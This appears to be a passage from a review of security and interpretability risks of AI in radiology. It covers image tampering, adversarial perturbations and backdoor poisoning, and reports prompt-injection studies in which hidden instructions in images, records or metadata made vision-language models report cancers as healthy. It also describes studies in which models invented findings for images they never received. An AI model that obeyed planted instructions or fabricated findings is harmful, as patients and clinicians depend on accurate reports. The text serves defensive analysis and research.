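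An attack on a supplier can also disrupt care at the hospitals that depend on it. Siochi and colleagues describe attacks on a radiotherapy company whose cloud storage served more than 40 health systems. Yale New Haven Health, one of those systems, couldn't treat over 200 cancer patients for more than a week. Hospitals that run their AI through one vendor's cloud depend on it in the same way. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI specialists strive to minimize cybersecurity risks*, the radiologist Erik Ranschaert calls a single platform the safest option because it replaces five or ten separate contracts. A single platform does leave hospitals with fewer companies to check, but a break-in there would stop every tool they run through it.

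### Altered and synthetic images

An intruder who can write to the archive, or intercept images on the way to it, can change what a scan shows. In a 2019 experiment known as CT-GAN, Israeli researchers used a generative model to add tumours to lung CTs and to remove real ones. Shandong Wu of the University of Pittsburgh said at a 2022 meeting that fake lung cancer images had largely confused three experienced radiologists (*At RSNA, Experts Warn of Danger from Malicious Use of AI*, Healthcare Innovation, 2022). Five breast radiologists tested on fake mammograms spotted between 29% and 71% of them.

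If an attacker erased the nodule from the woman's CT, neither the AI programs nor the radiologist could find it. Her scan from two years ago would still show a 5-millimetre nodule, which could raise suspicion unless the attacker had erased it there too. At her next examination, the radiologist would compare the new scan with the altered one. A nodule added to a healthy patient's scan could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

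More recent studies have tested whether radiologists can recognise entirely synthetic images. *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman et al., 2026) tested 17 radiologists on 154 X-rays, half of them made with GPT-4o. Seven noticed synthetic images before anyone mentioned them. Once warned, the group classified 75% of the X-rays correctly. They classified 70% correctly in a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made with a specialised model. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Four language models did no better as a group; GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%.

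The radiologists' diagnoses were also about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic X-rays, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. They would therefore usually diagnose a fracture from a synthetic X-ray that showed one.

Fake CTs may be harder to detect than fake X-rays. In a separate study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, radiologists recognised 91% of synthetic X-rays but only 70% of synthetic CTs. A small alteration to a real scan could be even harder to detect, because nearly all of the image is genuine.

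Having radiologists look carefully for fake X-rays would not be a practical defence, even if they correctly classified 75% of fakes and 75% of genuine images. If one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, they would wrongly suspect about 2,500 genuine X-rays for every fake one in the archive.

### Small changes that mislead a classifier

An attacker can also leave the visible content alone and make changes too faint to see, chosen to push a model's score in one direction. Suppose a detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

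ε × (the sum of the sizes of all the weights).

A CT slice has 262,144 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each weight has a size of 0.002 and ε is 0.004 (about one shade of grey in 256), the attack lowers the score by about 2.1. In the mammography example with a threshold of 1.645, a typical woman with cancer would have her score reduced from 2.9 to 0.8, so the AI would not flag her. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only 0.004, because most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore pass a test with noisy images and still be easy to fool. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they have the same weakness.

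An attacker may not need access to the hospital's model. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes attacks on medical vision-language models in which the attacker develops changes to an image using openly available substitute models, then relies on those changes to also fool the target model. The attacker alters the background of the image, aiming for a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible.

Since the radiologist still sees the true picture, the harm depends on what the AI's answer controls. If the clot detector were fooled, the woman would wait longer. In a breast screening service where AI has replaced the second reader, a fooled AI would make one of the two readings worthless.

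### Poisoned training data and altered models

An attacker with access to the training data can build an error into the model. The crudest method is to change labels, but this lowers overall accuracy, and ordinary testing may reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find. To create one, the attacker adds training images that contain a particular mark and labels them all normal, so the model learns to classify any image with that mark as normal.

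Suppose a nodule detector has a backdoor that makes it miss every nodule on scans with a certain mark, while it finds 90% of nodules on other scans. A hospital that tests it on 1,000 of its own scans, none of which has the mark, will measure a sensitivity of about 90%. The test therefore won't distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one.

Language models have a similar weakness. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports laboratory attacks in which poisoned examples added during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, changed the model's medical recommendations.

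Poisoning can affect many systems because developers share data and models. Many chest X-ray programs are trained on the same few public collections, and several vendors may adapt the same foundation model. Two detectors from different companies could then have the same backdoor, and the same mark on an image would fool both.

Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without sending their images anywhere, protects patients' privacy but makes poisoned data harder to spot, because the organisers can't look through the images. An attacker could instead replace the finished model file on the hospital's server, which would change every result from then on.

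### Instructions hidden in images and text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of input. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to that stream that the model treats as an instruction instead of data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured system to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. An attacker who never uses the system can also plant the text, for instance in a referral letter, a DICOM header or the image itself.

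Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on four models from 2024. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, nine of them liver scans by CT, MRI or ultrasound, and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed the instruction in the typed request, in the image itself or in the preceding image, and made some versions too faint or too small for a person to notice easily.

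| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All 18 images showed cancer, so the test couldn't show whether a hidden instruction would also make a model report a disease that wasn't there. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested for both kinds of error with surgical videos. On ten clips without bleeding, a false message that there was bleeding cut one model's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Over eight tasks and 100 clips, a message displayed throughout the video reduced the accuracy of the most resistant model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 50%. The accuracy of the other three fell to between 16% and 24%. Messages disguised as ordinary device information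 also worked, though usually less well.

Prompt injection can succeed with text alone. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models, and the injected text succeeded in 94.4% of trials. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The newest model in the surgical study was the most resistant, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy.

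The report writer is an obvious target because it reads text from many sources. An instruction in an outside hospital's letter could make it omit the woman's nodule from the draft even though the nodule detector had found it. Adding agents may not help. In the medical multi-agent systems that *The Model Knows Better* (2026) examines, every agent reads the same record, so one false passage reaches all of them, much as the planted cue reached both channels in the skin-lesion experiment.

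### Agents that write to records and order tests

A model that only drafts text can do limited damage, because a radiologist may correct the draft. An agent that can file reports, change priorities or order scans can act on a hidden instruction before anyone reads its output.

The fine-tuning study also tested manipulated prompts, using real patient records. GPT-4 recommended a CT for 49% of patients under normal conditions and for 90% with the manipulated prompts. The model only made recommendations, but if an agent placed those orders itself, patients would receive unnecessary radiation, the scanner queue would lengthen, and every AI program later in the network would have more scans to process.

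*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tests attacks of this kind on a healthcare workflow that reads X-rays. It puts the instructions either in free-text fields about the patient's visit or in the metadata of stored X-ray records, which the system retrieves when they resemble the current case. One poisoned record could therefore affect many later patients with similar X-rays. Of the 40 attacks through these two routes, 16 aimed to change a diagnosis, 14 to reveal data or hidden context, 5 to make the agent use a tool it shouldn't, and 5 to take over its output.

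These are experiments too, but researchers have found the same weakness in a commercial product outside medicine. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft office assistant that let attackers extract data by hiding instructions in an email, without the user clicking on anything.

### What each defence fails to stop

Encrypted transfer prevents an outsider from reading or changing images as they travel between two machines. It does not protect against an intruder who already controls one of the machines. If someone alters a patient's scan inside the archive, the archive will send the altered version to an AI nodule detector over the encrypted connection.

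Network segmentation divides a hospital's network into zones and blocks most traffic between them. At a proton therapy centre described by Siochi and colleagues, ransomware disabled the desktop computers, phones and planning system but not the treatment machines, which were behind firewalls and ran a different operating system. A network of AI programs is harder to divide, because the orchestrator needs access to the archive, the programs and often a vendor's cloud. Each permitted connection is a possible way in for an attacker, and the attack at Vermont came through a laptop that was allowed to connect.

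Digital signatures can reveal any tampering that happens after an image is signed. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a code from each image, and any other component can check that code with a matching public key. If a single pixel has changed, the check fails. RSNA's release recommends signatures linked to the technologist who takes the image, along with invisible watermarks. A signature can't show whether an image was already false when the scanner signed it. The check also fails after legitimate changes, such as when an AI program removes noise, so that program has to sign its own version. An intruder who controls the program can then sign any image. Old scans have no signatures, so a hospital that rejects unsigned images can't use patients' earlier scans.

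Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs. An agent that can draft a report but not file it, and suggest a scan but not order it, can't carry out much of what an attacker asks for in a hidden instruction, though it can still write a false draft. The redesigned workflow in *Why Trust Your Agent?* goes further and blocks one of the paper's three attack routes by keeping fields sent from the user's side out of the model's instructions.

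A software inventory lists a product's components, including third-party ones. A hospital can check the list against public databases of known flaws, but this won't reveal unreported flaws. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues found 420 servers running what was then the latest version of a common DICOM toolkit. A few months later, researchers disclosed a flaw in that version that lets an attacker run code remotely. Known flaws can also remain unfixed, as on 700 other servers that still had a similar flaw made public in 2022.

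Input checks look for signs of an attack before a model processes an image or text. They work best against attacks their designers expected. Two of the detectors tested in *The Model Knows Better* flag a whole record if they find anything suspicious, and the system then gives no answer. An attacker who only wants to stop the service could trigger such a detector deliberately. The paper proposes a checker that compares each interpretation in a record with the patient's observations and with medical knowledge. It rejects a note that contradicts them, but would have less reliable evidence to check against if the attacker had falsified the observations.

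Using a second model to check the first isn't a reliable defense. Clusmann and colleagues had another copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but this failed for three of the four models. Instructing the model to behave ethically also failed for those three, though it reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%. Hidden text can't override a fixed rule that no agent may order a CT without a doctor's approval, but such a rule doesn't detect a false sentence in a report.

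Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to a model's training data, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. This makes attacks that use such alterations harder, but protects much less against kinds of alteration that were not in the training data. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so a hospital would need to repeat its accuracy tests afterwards, at the thresholds it uses in practice.

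### Rules for new devices and the problem of old ones

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for new "cyber devices", which are broadly devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Most networked radiology software fits that description.

A manufacturer seeking FDA authorisation for a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device is on sale. It must also supply a software inventory, have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates, including urgent ones for critical flaws.

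The law applies to each manufacturer's application. It doesn't require hospitals to install the updates, close open ports or separate their archives from the internet. A manufacturer can secure its nodule detector thoroughly and still not know that the hospital's orchestrator accepts results from any machine.

It also excludes devices that the FDA authorised earlier, unless the manufacturer submits a new application. Scanners are expensive and hospitals keep them for many years, often after security updates for their operating systems have ended. TrendAI found 321 exposed installations of a 2009 version of one image viewer. Yaben and colleagues argue that the vulnerable systems they found must be either uncertified products or certified ones that hospitals run without meeting the labelled security requirements. These two categories seem incomplete, because an old device may have met every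 rule in force when it was sold.

If a hospital can't update a scanner, it can put the scanner in a separate network zone and connect it through a gateway, a newer computer that encrypts the scanner's traffic and blocks all other traffic. The scanner remains vulnerable to anyone who gets past the gateway, and the gateway is another component that can fail.

### The societies' 2019 warning

Geis and colleagues wrote that radiology had no defence against adversarial attacks, but that potential solutions might exist. Some now exist, so the claim is no longer true of every attack. A hospital can sign its images at the scanner to detect later tampering, and restrict its agents to limit what a hidden instruction can do. However, DICOM offered signatures and encryption well before 2019, and the internet scans show that thousands of systems still run without even encryption.

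The claim is better supported for inputs designed to fool a model. No defence described here stops all faint image changes or all hidden instructions, and attackers can now fool vision-language models with a written sentence, without using any mathematics. Radiology has ways to make these attacks harder and limit the damage, but a hospital could not rely on any one of them alone.

The societies also warned, correctly, that too much transparency could help attackers. Wu described attacks by people who know a model's parameters as especially powerful, and *Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices* shows that the software information hospitals use to find weaknesses can also help someone plan an attack. But secrecy protects less than it seems to, because attackers can practise on open models, and Clusmann and colleagues misled models without access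 to their internals.

To protect its patients, a hospital needs the software inventory, the sources of the training data and a list of known failures. The vendor can supply these under contract without publishing them. Signing keys and the layout of the hospital's network should stay secret, which doesn't make it harder for a radiologist to judge whether a result is right.

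## Why a single model's reasoning is hard to read

If a vendor gave the hospital its clot detector's code, training data and every internal number, engineers could repeat each calculation behind the woman's clot score. They still couldn't explain the score in terms a radiologist would recognise, because the calculations don't correspond to radiological signs.

### How an X-ray becomes a score

Older detection programs measured features that people had chosen, such as the size, shape or texture of a region. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2021) explain in *The augmented radiologist* that a deep learning program learns its own features from the training images. An engineer could find the code that computed a nodule's roundness in an older program, but a deep network has no such code.

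In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained one such network, DenseNet-121, on X-rays from the NIH to score 14 findings. Software first shrinks each X-ray to 320 × 320 pixels. In each of the network's many layers, small filters then slide across the image, multiply the values beneath them by learned weights and add up the results. Early filters typically respond to edges and spots, and later ones to combinations of these.

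The final layers produce 1,024 grids, each with 10 × 10 numbers. Each grid shows how strongly one learned feature appears in different parts of the X-ray. The network averages each grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers, *a*₁ to *a*₁₀₂₄, for the whole X-ray. For each finding, it then computes

score = *b* + *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄ × *a*₁₀₂₄,

where *b* and the weights *w* are numbers set in training. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. All 14 findings use the same 1,024 numbers with different weights. The score for pneumonia therefore draws on the same features as the score for an enlarged heart.

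Training adjusts the weights to make the final scores right, but it doesn't reward the network for keeping each radiological sign in one place. A network can represent more signs than it has units (the individual numbers that a layer computes). In this invented example, two units represent three signs.

| Finding present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 1 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | −0.5 | 0.87 |
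| Collapsed lung | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three findings, so a value of −0.5 there could mean an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. The next layer can still detect an enlarged heart by multiplying unit 1 by −0.5 and unit 2 by 0.87 and adding the results. This gives 1 for an enlarged heart and −0.5 for either of the other findings, and the network can set negative values to zero. The method becomes less reliable when findings occur together. A patient with both an enlarged heart and fluid would get a heart reading of 0.5 instead of 1.

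This packing of many features into fewer units is called superposition. The two units are easy to decode with the table, but a real network may have thousands of features across thousands of units, and nobody has a table for those.

### Knowing how, why and when

Knowing how a model is built means knowing its layers, weights and training data. Knowing why it gave a particular output means knowing what in the image produced the score and what would have changed it. Knowing when it will fail means being able to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Geis and colleagues used "explainability" for both knowing why a model gave an output and knowing when it will fail, but a hospital can know one without the other.

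Chapagai and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 themselves, so they knew exactly how it was built. With thresholds set on NIH data, it flagged 42% of the NIH X-rays that showed oedema (fluid in the lungs), but one in 121 of those from Stanford. The team learned this by testing the network on Stanford images that radiologists had labelled, not by examining its weights. Similarly, a hospital's tests could show that its detector often misses nodules behind the heart without showing why.

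### How saliency maps work

A saliency map is a heat map meant to show which image regions most influenced a model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If *x* is the image and *S*(*x*) the score, the map is

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*.

If the gradient at one pixel is 0.3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. Attackers can use the same gradient to choose faint changes that fool a classifier.

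A gradient measures only how the score responds to small changes in the image, so it can mislead. If a collapsed lung is so obvious that the score has levelled off near its maximum, slightly altering the lung's pixels barely changes the score. The map may then be faint where the evidence is strongest. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a series of images from a blank one to the real one.

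Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the 10 × 10 grids instead of the pixels. It multiplies each feature's grid by that feature's weight for the finding, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is coarse. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each square covers about 3.5 centimetres, more than four times the width of the woman's nodule.

In networks like DenseNet-121, the average of the full Grad-CAM map, including its negative values, is exactly the score minus *b*. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map therefore spreads the score over the image and isn't a separate check on it.

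### Testing a map by scrambling the model

A saliency map that explains a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

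Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps from a scrambled network as from a trained one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. On a chest X-ray, such a map could trace the ribs and heart convincingly regardless of what the model had learned.

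*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied a similar test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, and both methods that had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' study passed. A method's result on one set of images is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

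Arun and colleagues ran several tests on eight methods, and each method failed at least one. XRAI, which located disease best, failed the scrambling test. When the team trained the same kind of network twice on X-rays of collapsed lungs, the two versions often gave quite different maps of the same image. The methods' average similarity scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.98 for networks trained to outline the collapsed lung directly.

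### Comparing maps with radiologists

Grad-CAM maps can also be compared with radiologists' outlines. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the map's hottest point fell inside an outline drawn by radiologists for 520 findings on Stanford X-rays. It did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into patches and compares them. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely by finding. With DenseNet-121, the hottest point fell inside the outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts in NIH X-rays, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in X-rays from Hanoi.

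An enlarged heart is also easy to locate because it is big and always in about the same place. Arun and colleagues controlled for this by averaging the radiologists' outlines of collapsed lungs from other patients and using that average as the "map" for every X-ray. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this average scored 0.142. Only XRAI was significantly better, at 0.224, and a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404.

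Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021). They tracked the eyes of five radiologists, and on one measure Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists' gaze matched one another's. But radiologists look at many places that turn out to be normal, so a match with their gaze doesn't show that the model used the right evidence.

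A mismatch between the heat map and the lesion is also hard to interpret, because nobody has a correct map for comparison. If the map highlights an area outside the lesion, it may describe the model poorly, or it may correctly show that the model relies on a shortcut such as a hospital's metal marker.

### Can a heat map reveal an error?

A radiologist mainly needs to know whether this particular flag is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps help with that, using 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each map they computed

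enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies).

If 90% of the heat falls in a chest that fills 60% of the picture, enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated in the chest than in the rest of the picture.

If plausible maps tended to accompany correct answers, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for separating DenseNet-121's correct flags from its wrong ones, first by enrichment and then by the model's confidence. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and the threshold.

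| X-rays from | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heat maps did not help identify false flags at the NIH and Stanford. In Hanoi they helped somewhat, but less than the model's own confidence did. Discarding the half of the Hanoi flags in which the model was least confident cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while discarding the half with the lowest heat-map enrichment cut it only to 50.3%.

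Combining the two measures didn't help either. The team fitted a formula on NIH data, where wrong answers had slightly more concentrated maps, so the formula treated concentration as evidence that a flag was wrong. In the Hanoi data the relationship was reversed, and adding enrichment made error detection worse. A hospital could therefore have calibrated such a check before installing it and still been misled by it.

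The Grad-CAM maps had passed the scrambling test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. They failed to expose errors because a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map correctly highlights it. Chapagai and colleagues tried two other mapping methods on a smaller set of X-rays and got similar results. But they summarised each map with a single number, its enrichment, and didn't ask radiologists to read the maps, so a person might notice something that enrichment misses.

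### Counterfactual images

A saliency map marks a region of an X-ray but doesn't show what about that region mattered. A counterfactual image shows how the X-ray would have to differ for the classifier to change its answer. To make one, software uses a generative model to compress the X-ray into a short list of numbers, adjusts those numbers step by step to lower the classifier's score, and turns them back into an image. If the classifier had flagged an enlarged heart, the heart in the new image should be smaller. If the heart stays the same but a metal marker disappears, the classifier was probably using the marker.

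DeGrave and colleagues made simple counterfactual images by pasting markers into X-rays by hand, which raised the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19. Unlike a heat map, an altered image lets anyone measure the effect of the change by running the classifier on it.

The generative model is necessary because the smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's answer is usually a faint pattern of the kind an attacker would use, which explains nothing to a radiologist. But the explanation then depends on a second opaque model. If most patients with large hearts in that model's training data also had pacemakers, it might remove the pacemaker while shrinking the heart, and nobody could tell which change lowered the classifier's score.

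### Models built on named concepts

A concept-based model has to express its reasoning in terms that people chose. One part of the model estimates named properties from the image, and a simple formula combines them into the final score. An invented model for lung nodules might rate three properties from 0 to 1 and compute

score = 2 × spiky edge + 3 × growth + 1 × solidity − 3.

If the woman's nodule gets 0.2 for a spiky edge, 0.9 for growth and 0.8 for solidity, her score is 0.9, which converts to a 71% risk of cancer. A radiologist can see that growth contributed most. If the radiologist thinks the edge is clearly spiky, they can change 0.2 to 1, and the risk rises to 92%.

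The formula is easy to read, but the three properties are still estimated by a deep network, whose estimates are as hard to explain as any other score. The estimates can also carry hidden information. If developers train the network and the formula together, the network may learn to output 0.3 instead of 0.2 for a spiky edge on images from a cancer hospital, because this makes the final score more accurate. The radiologist would think the number described only the nodule's edge. Developers also need images labelled for every property, which costs much more than a single label of "cancer" or "no cancer".

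### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of imposing concepts on a model, researchers can search for the ones it has already learned. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the numbers *x* from one layer of the original model, converts them into a longer list of features *f*, and rebuilds *x* from that list:

*f* = σ(*W* × *x* + *b*), rebuilt *x* = *V* × *f* + *c*.

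Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals. The function σ sets all but the strongest features to zero, so each image is represented by only a few. In the two-unit example, a successful autoencoder would produce three features, one for each finding.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports from chest X-rays. The autoencoder converted 4,096 numbers from a middle layer into 16,384 features, with about 256 active at a time. The team gave GPT-4o, a language model, examples in which a feature was active or inactive and had it describe the feature. They then measured how well a language model could predict from that description when the feature would be active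 in new examples.

Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score random answers would achieve. The clear features included one for the placement or removal of chest tubes and one for the word "however" before a possible problem. The share of meaningful features may be higher, because GPT-4o received only text and would probably have missed a feature tied to a visual pattern that reports seldom mention. The team left out the images because they doubted that GPT-4o could interpret chest X-rays.

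Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether the features did what their descriptions implied. They strengthened one feature at a time while MAIRA-2 wrote 7,906 reports. Even the best feature changed the intended topic and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. Strengthening a feature described as immediate notification by telephone added a collapsed lung and a second collection of fluid to one patient's report.

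Results have been cleaner for image models that don't write reports. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of two foundation models for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. They took the 100 features of each model that seemed to correspond most clearly to a single concept, and had a vision-language model describe them. A second copy of the vision-language model, given five descriptions to choose from, picked the right one for 83 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose model, and 70 of BiomedParse, a medical one, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

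Those features describe things like the body part, scan type and slice direction. No radiologist checked the descriptions, and because the images showed normal anatomy, the study can't show whether either model has a clear feature for a clot or a tumour. A breast imaging model does seem to have disease features. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) found features that often lined up with masses and suspicious calcifications, and others that reflected irrelevant factors influencing the model's decisions.

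### Written reasoning from vision-language models

A vision-language model can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may not show how it reached that answer. For example, it might write that there is a rounded density with irregular edges in the right upper lobe, and that cancer is therefore possible. This reads like a radiologist's reasoning, but the model produces it like any other text, by choosing likely next words. That process doesn't ensure that the words describe the calculations behind the answer, or that the image played any part in it.

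In *Mirage* (2026), a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without the pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the time without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. When the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models answered this way 90% to 100% of the time.

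GPT-5 wrote an orderly report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro described a bright area in the left side of a non-existent brain MRI and diagnosed a stroke. Gemini 3 Pro was also asked 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of missing image, with a note claiming that the image was attached. Diagnoses of disease far outnumbered normal results, and many were of conditions that need urgent treatment.

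The team then tested four models on six standard question sets, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. That ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, one of the radiology sets, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would still score about 50%, or 71% of its usual accuracy.

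The results for MedXpertQA-MM are easier to judge because each of its 2,000 medical questions has five options, so guessing would get only 20% right. The figures without images are calculated from the team's counts of correct answers.

| Model | With images | Without images | With images, on questions no model got right without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
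| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

All three models did much better than chance without images, partly because many questions describe the patient in words. They did much better again with images, so they were using them. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy the images brought. Their figures contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 39.9 percentage points from the images here. The last column also calls for caution, because if three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of five-option questions. Removing every question that any model answered correctly therefore also removes many that do require the image.

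Researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from a collection called ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were written, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

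The team acknowledges that these experiments don't show that models ignore images in ordinary use. The paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The tested models also reported that the image was missing more often when people used them through a chat website than through the programming interface that hospital software would normally use.

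But the experiments do show that a fluent description is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer. A description is evidence that the model used the image only if the model would have been unlikely to write it without the image. If a model writes equally detailed reports with and without an X-ray, a radiologist can't tell from the text whether the model had one. In a hospital network, an image can go missing between components, and the model might then invent findings instead of reporting an error.

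To check whether an answer depends on the image, a developer has to change the input, by removing the image or swapping in another patient's, and see whether the answer changes. Asadi and colleagues say that a companion study of heart-imaging models used such comparisons to eliminate these invented descriptions without reducing diagnostic accuracy. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also compares answers with and without the image, then tests whether the answers that don't depend on it can be identified from the model's internal numbers. If they can, software might be able to warn a radiologist at the time. However, matching answers are only indirect evidence that the model ignored the image, because a model can correctly report clear lungs from an X-ray and also guess "clear lungs" without one.

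### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Geis and colleagues wrote in 2019 that models with better explainability "usually show worse performance". There is good reason to expect this, because a model restricted to three named properties of a nodule can't use other helpful information in the image, whereas an unrestricted network can.

The opposing argument is that the restriction reduces accuracy only slightly if people choose the properties well, and that developers can find and fix mistakes more easily in a model they can read. Some of an opaque model's extra accuracy may also be of no use in finding disease. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals' X-rays got much of its high score by telling the hospitals apart. An interpretable model that could not use the hospital's identity would have scored lower on that test without being any worse at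 finding pneumonia.

Recent results give each side some support. Wesp and colleagues measured how well the foundation models' outputs could identify anatomy. The AUC was 0.907 with all of BiomedParse's original numbers and about 0.80 with only the ten most useful sparse features. They report this as recovering 87.8% of performance, but chance alone gives an AUC of 0.5, so the ten features kept only about 73% of the advantage over chance. The autoencoder setting that gave DINOv3 its clearest features ranked only 11th of 32 for performance.

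The foundation model DINOv3 had much clearer features than the other, BiomedParse, and a marginally higher AUC, at 0.912. Nakka likewise found that further training made the mammography model's concepts easier to separate and its predictions more accurate. So although simplifying a model tends to make it less accurate, the more accurate of two models can also be easier to interpret.

Neither study settles the dispute, because both interpret an opaque network instead of replacing it. A fair test would train an interpretable detector and an opaque one on the same scans, then compare them at the thresholds a hospital would use. It would also have to include patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, where shortcuts are less likely to help the opaque detector.

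## Tracing a result through several components

When several programs contribute to a result, a doctor could understand each program separately and still be unable to explain the result. Salehi and colleagues, who work at Mayo Clinic, named this problem compound opacity in 2025. Besides the models themselves, they argue, a doctor would have to understand:

- **Messages between agents.** A nodule detector might pass on a location without its score, so the report writer can't tell a doubtful nodule from an obvious one.
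- **Rules for combining outputs.** If one program finds a clot and another doesn't, some rule determines what the draft report says.
- **Behaviour that arises from interaction.** In the earlier example of a detector update, tighter boxes led the measuring program to cut the edges off nodules, although neither program had a fault of its own.
- **Order and time.** If the report writer starts before the clot detector finishes, the draft leaves out the clot.

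A saliency map describes one model, so it can't show any of this.

### The lung cancer staging case

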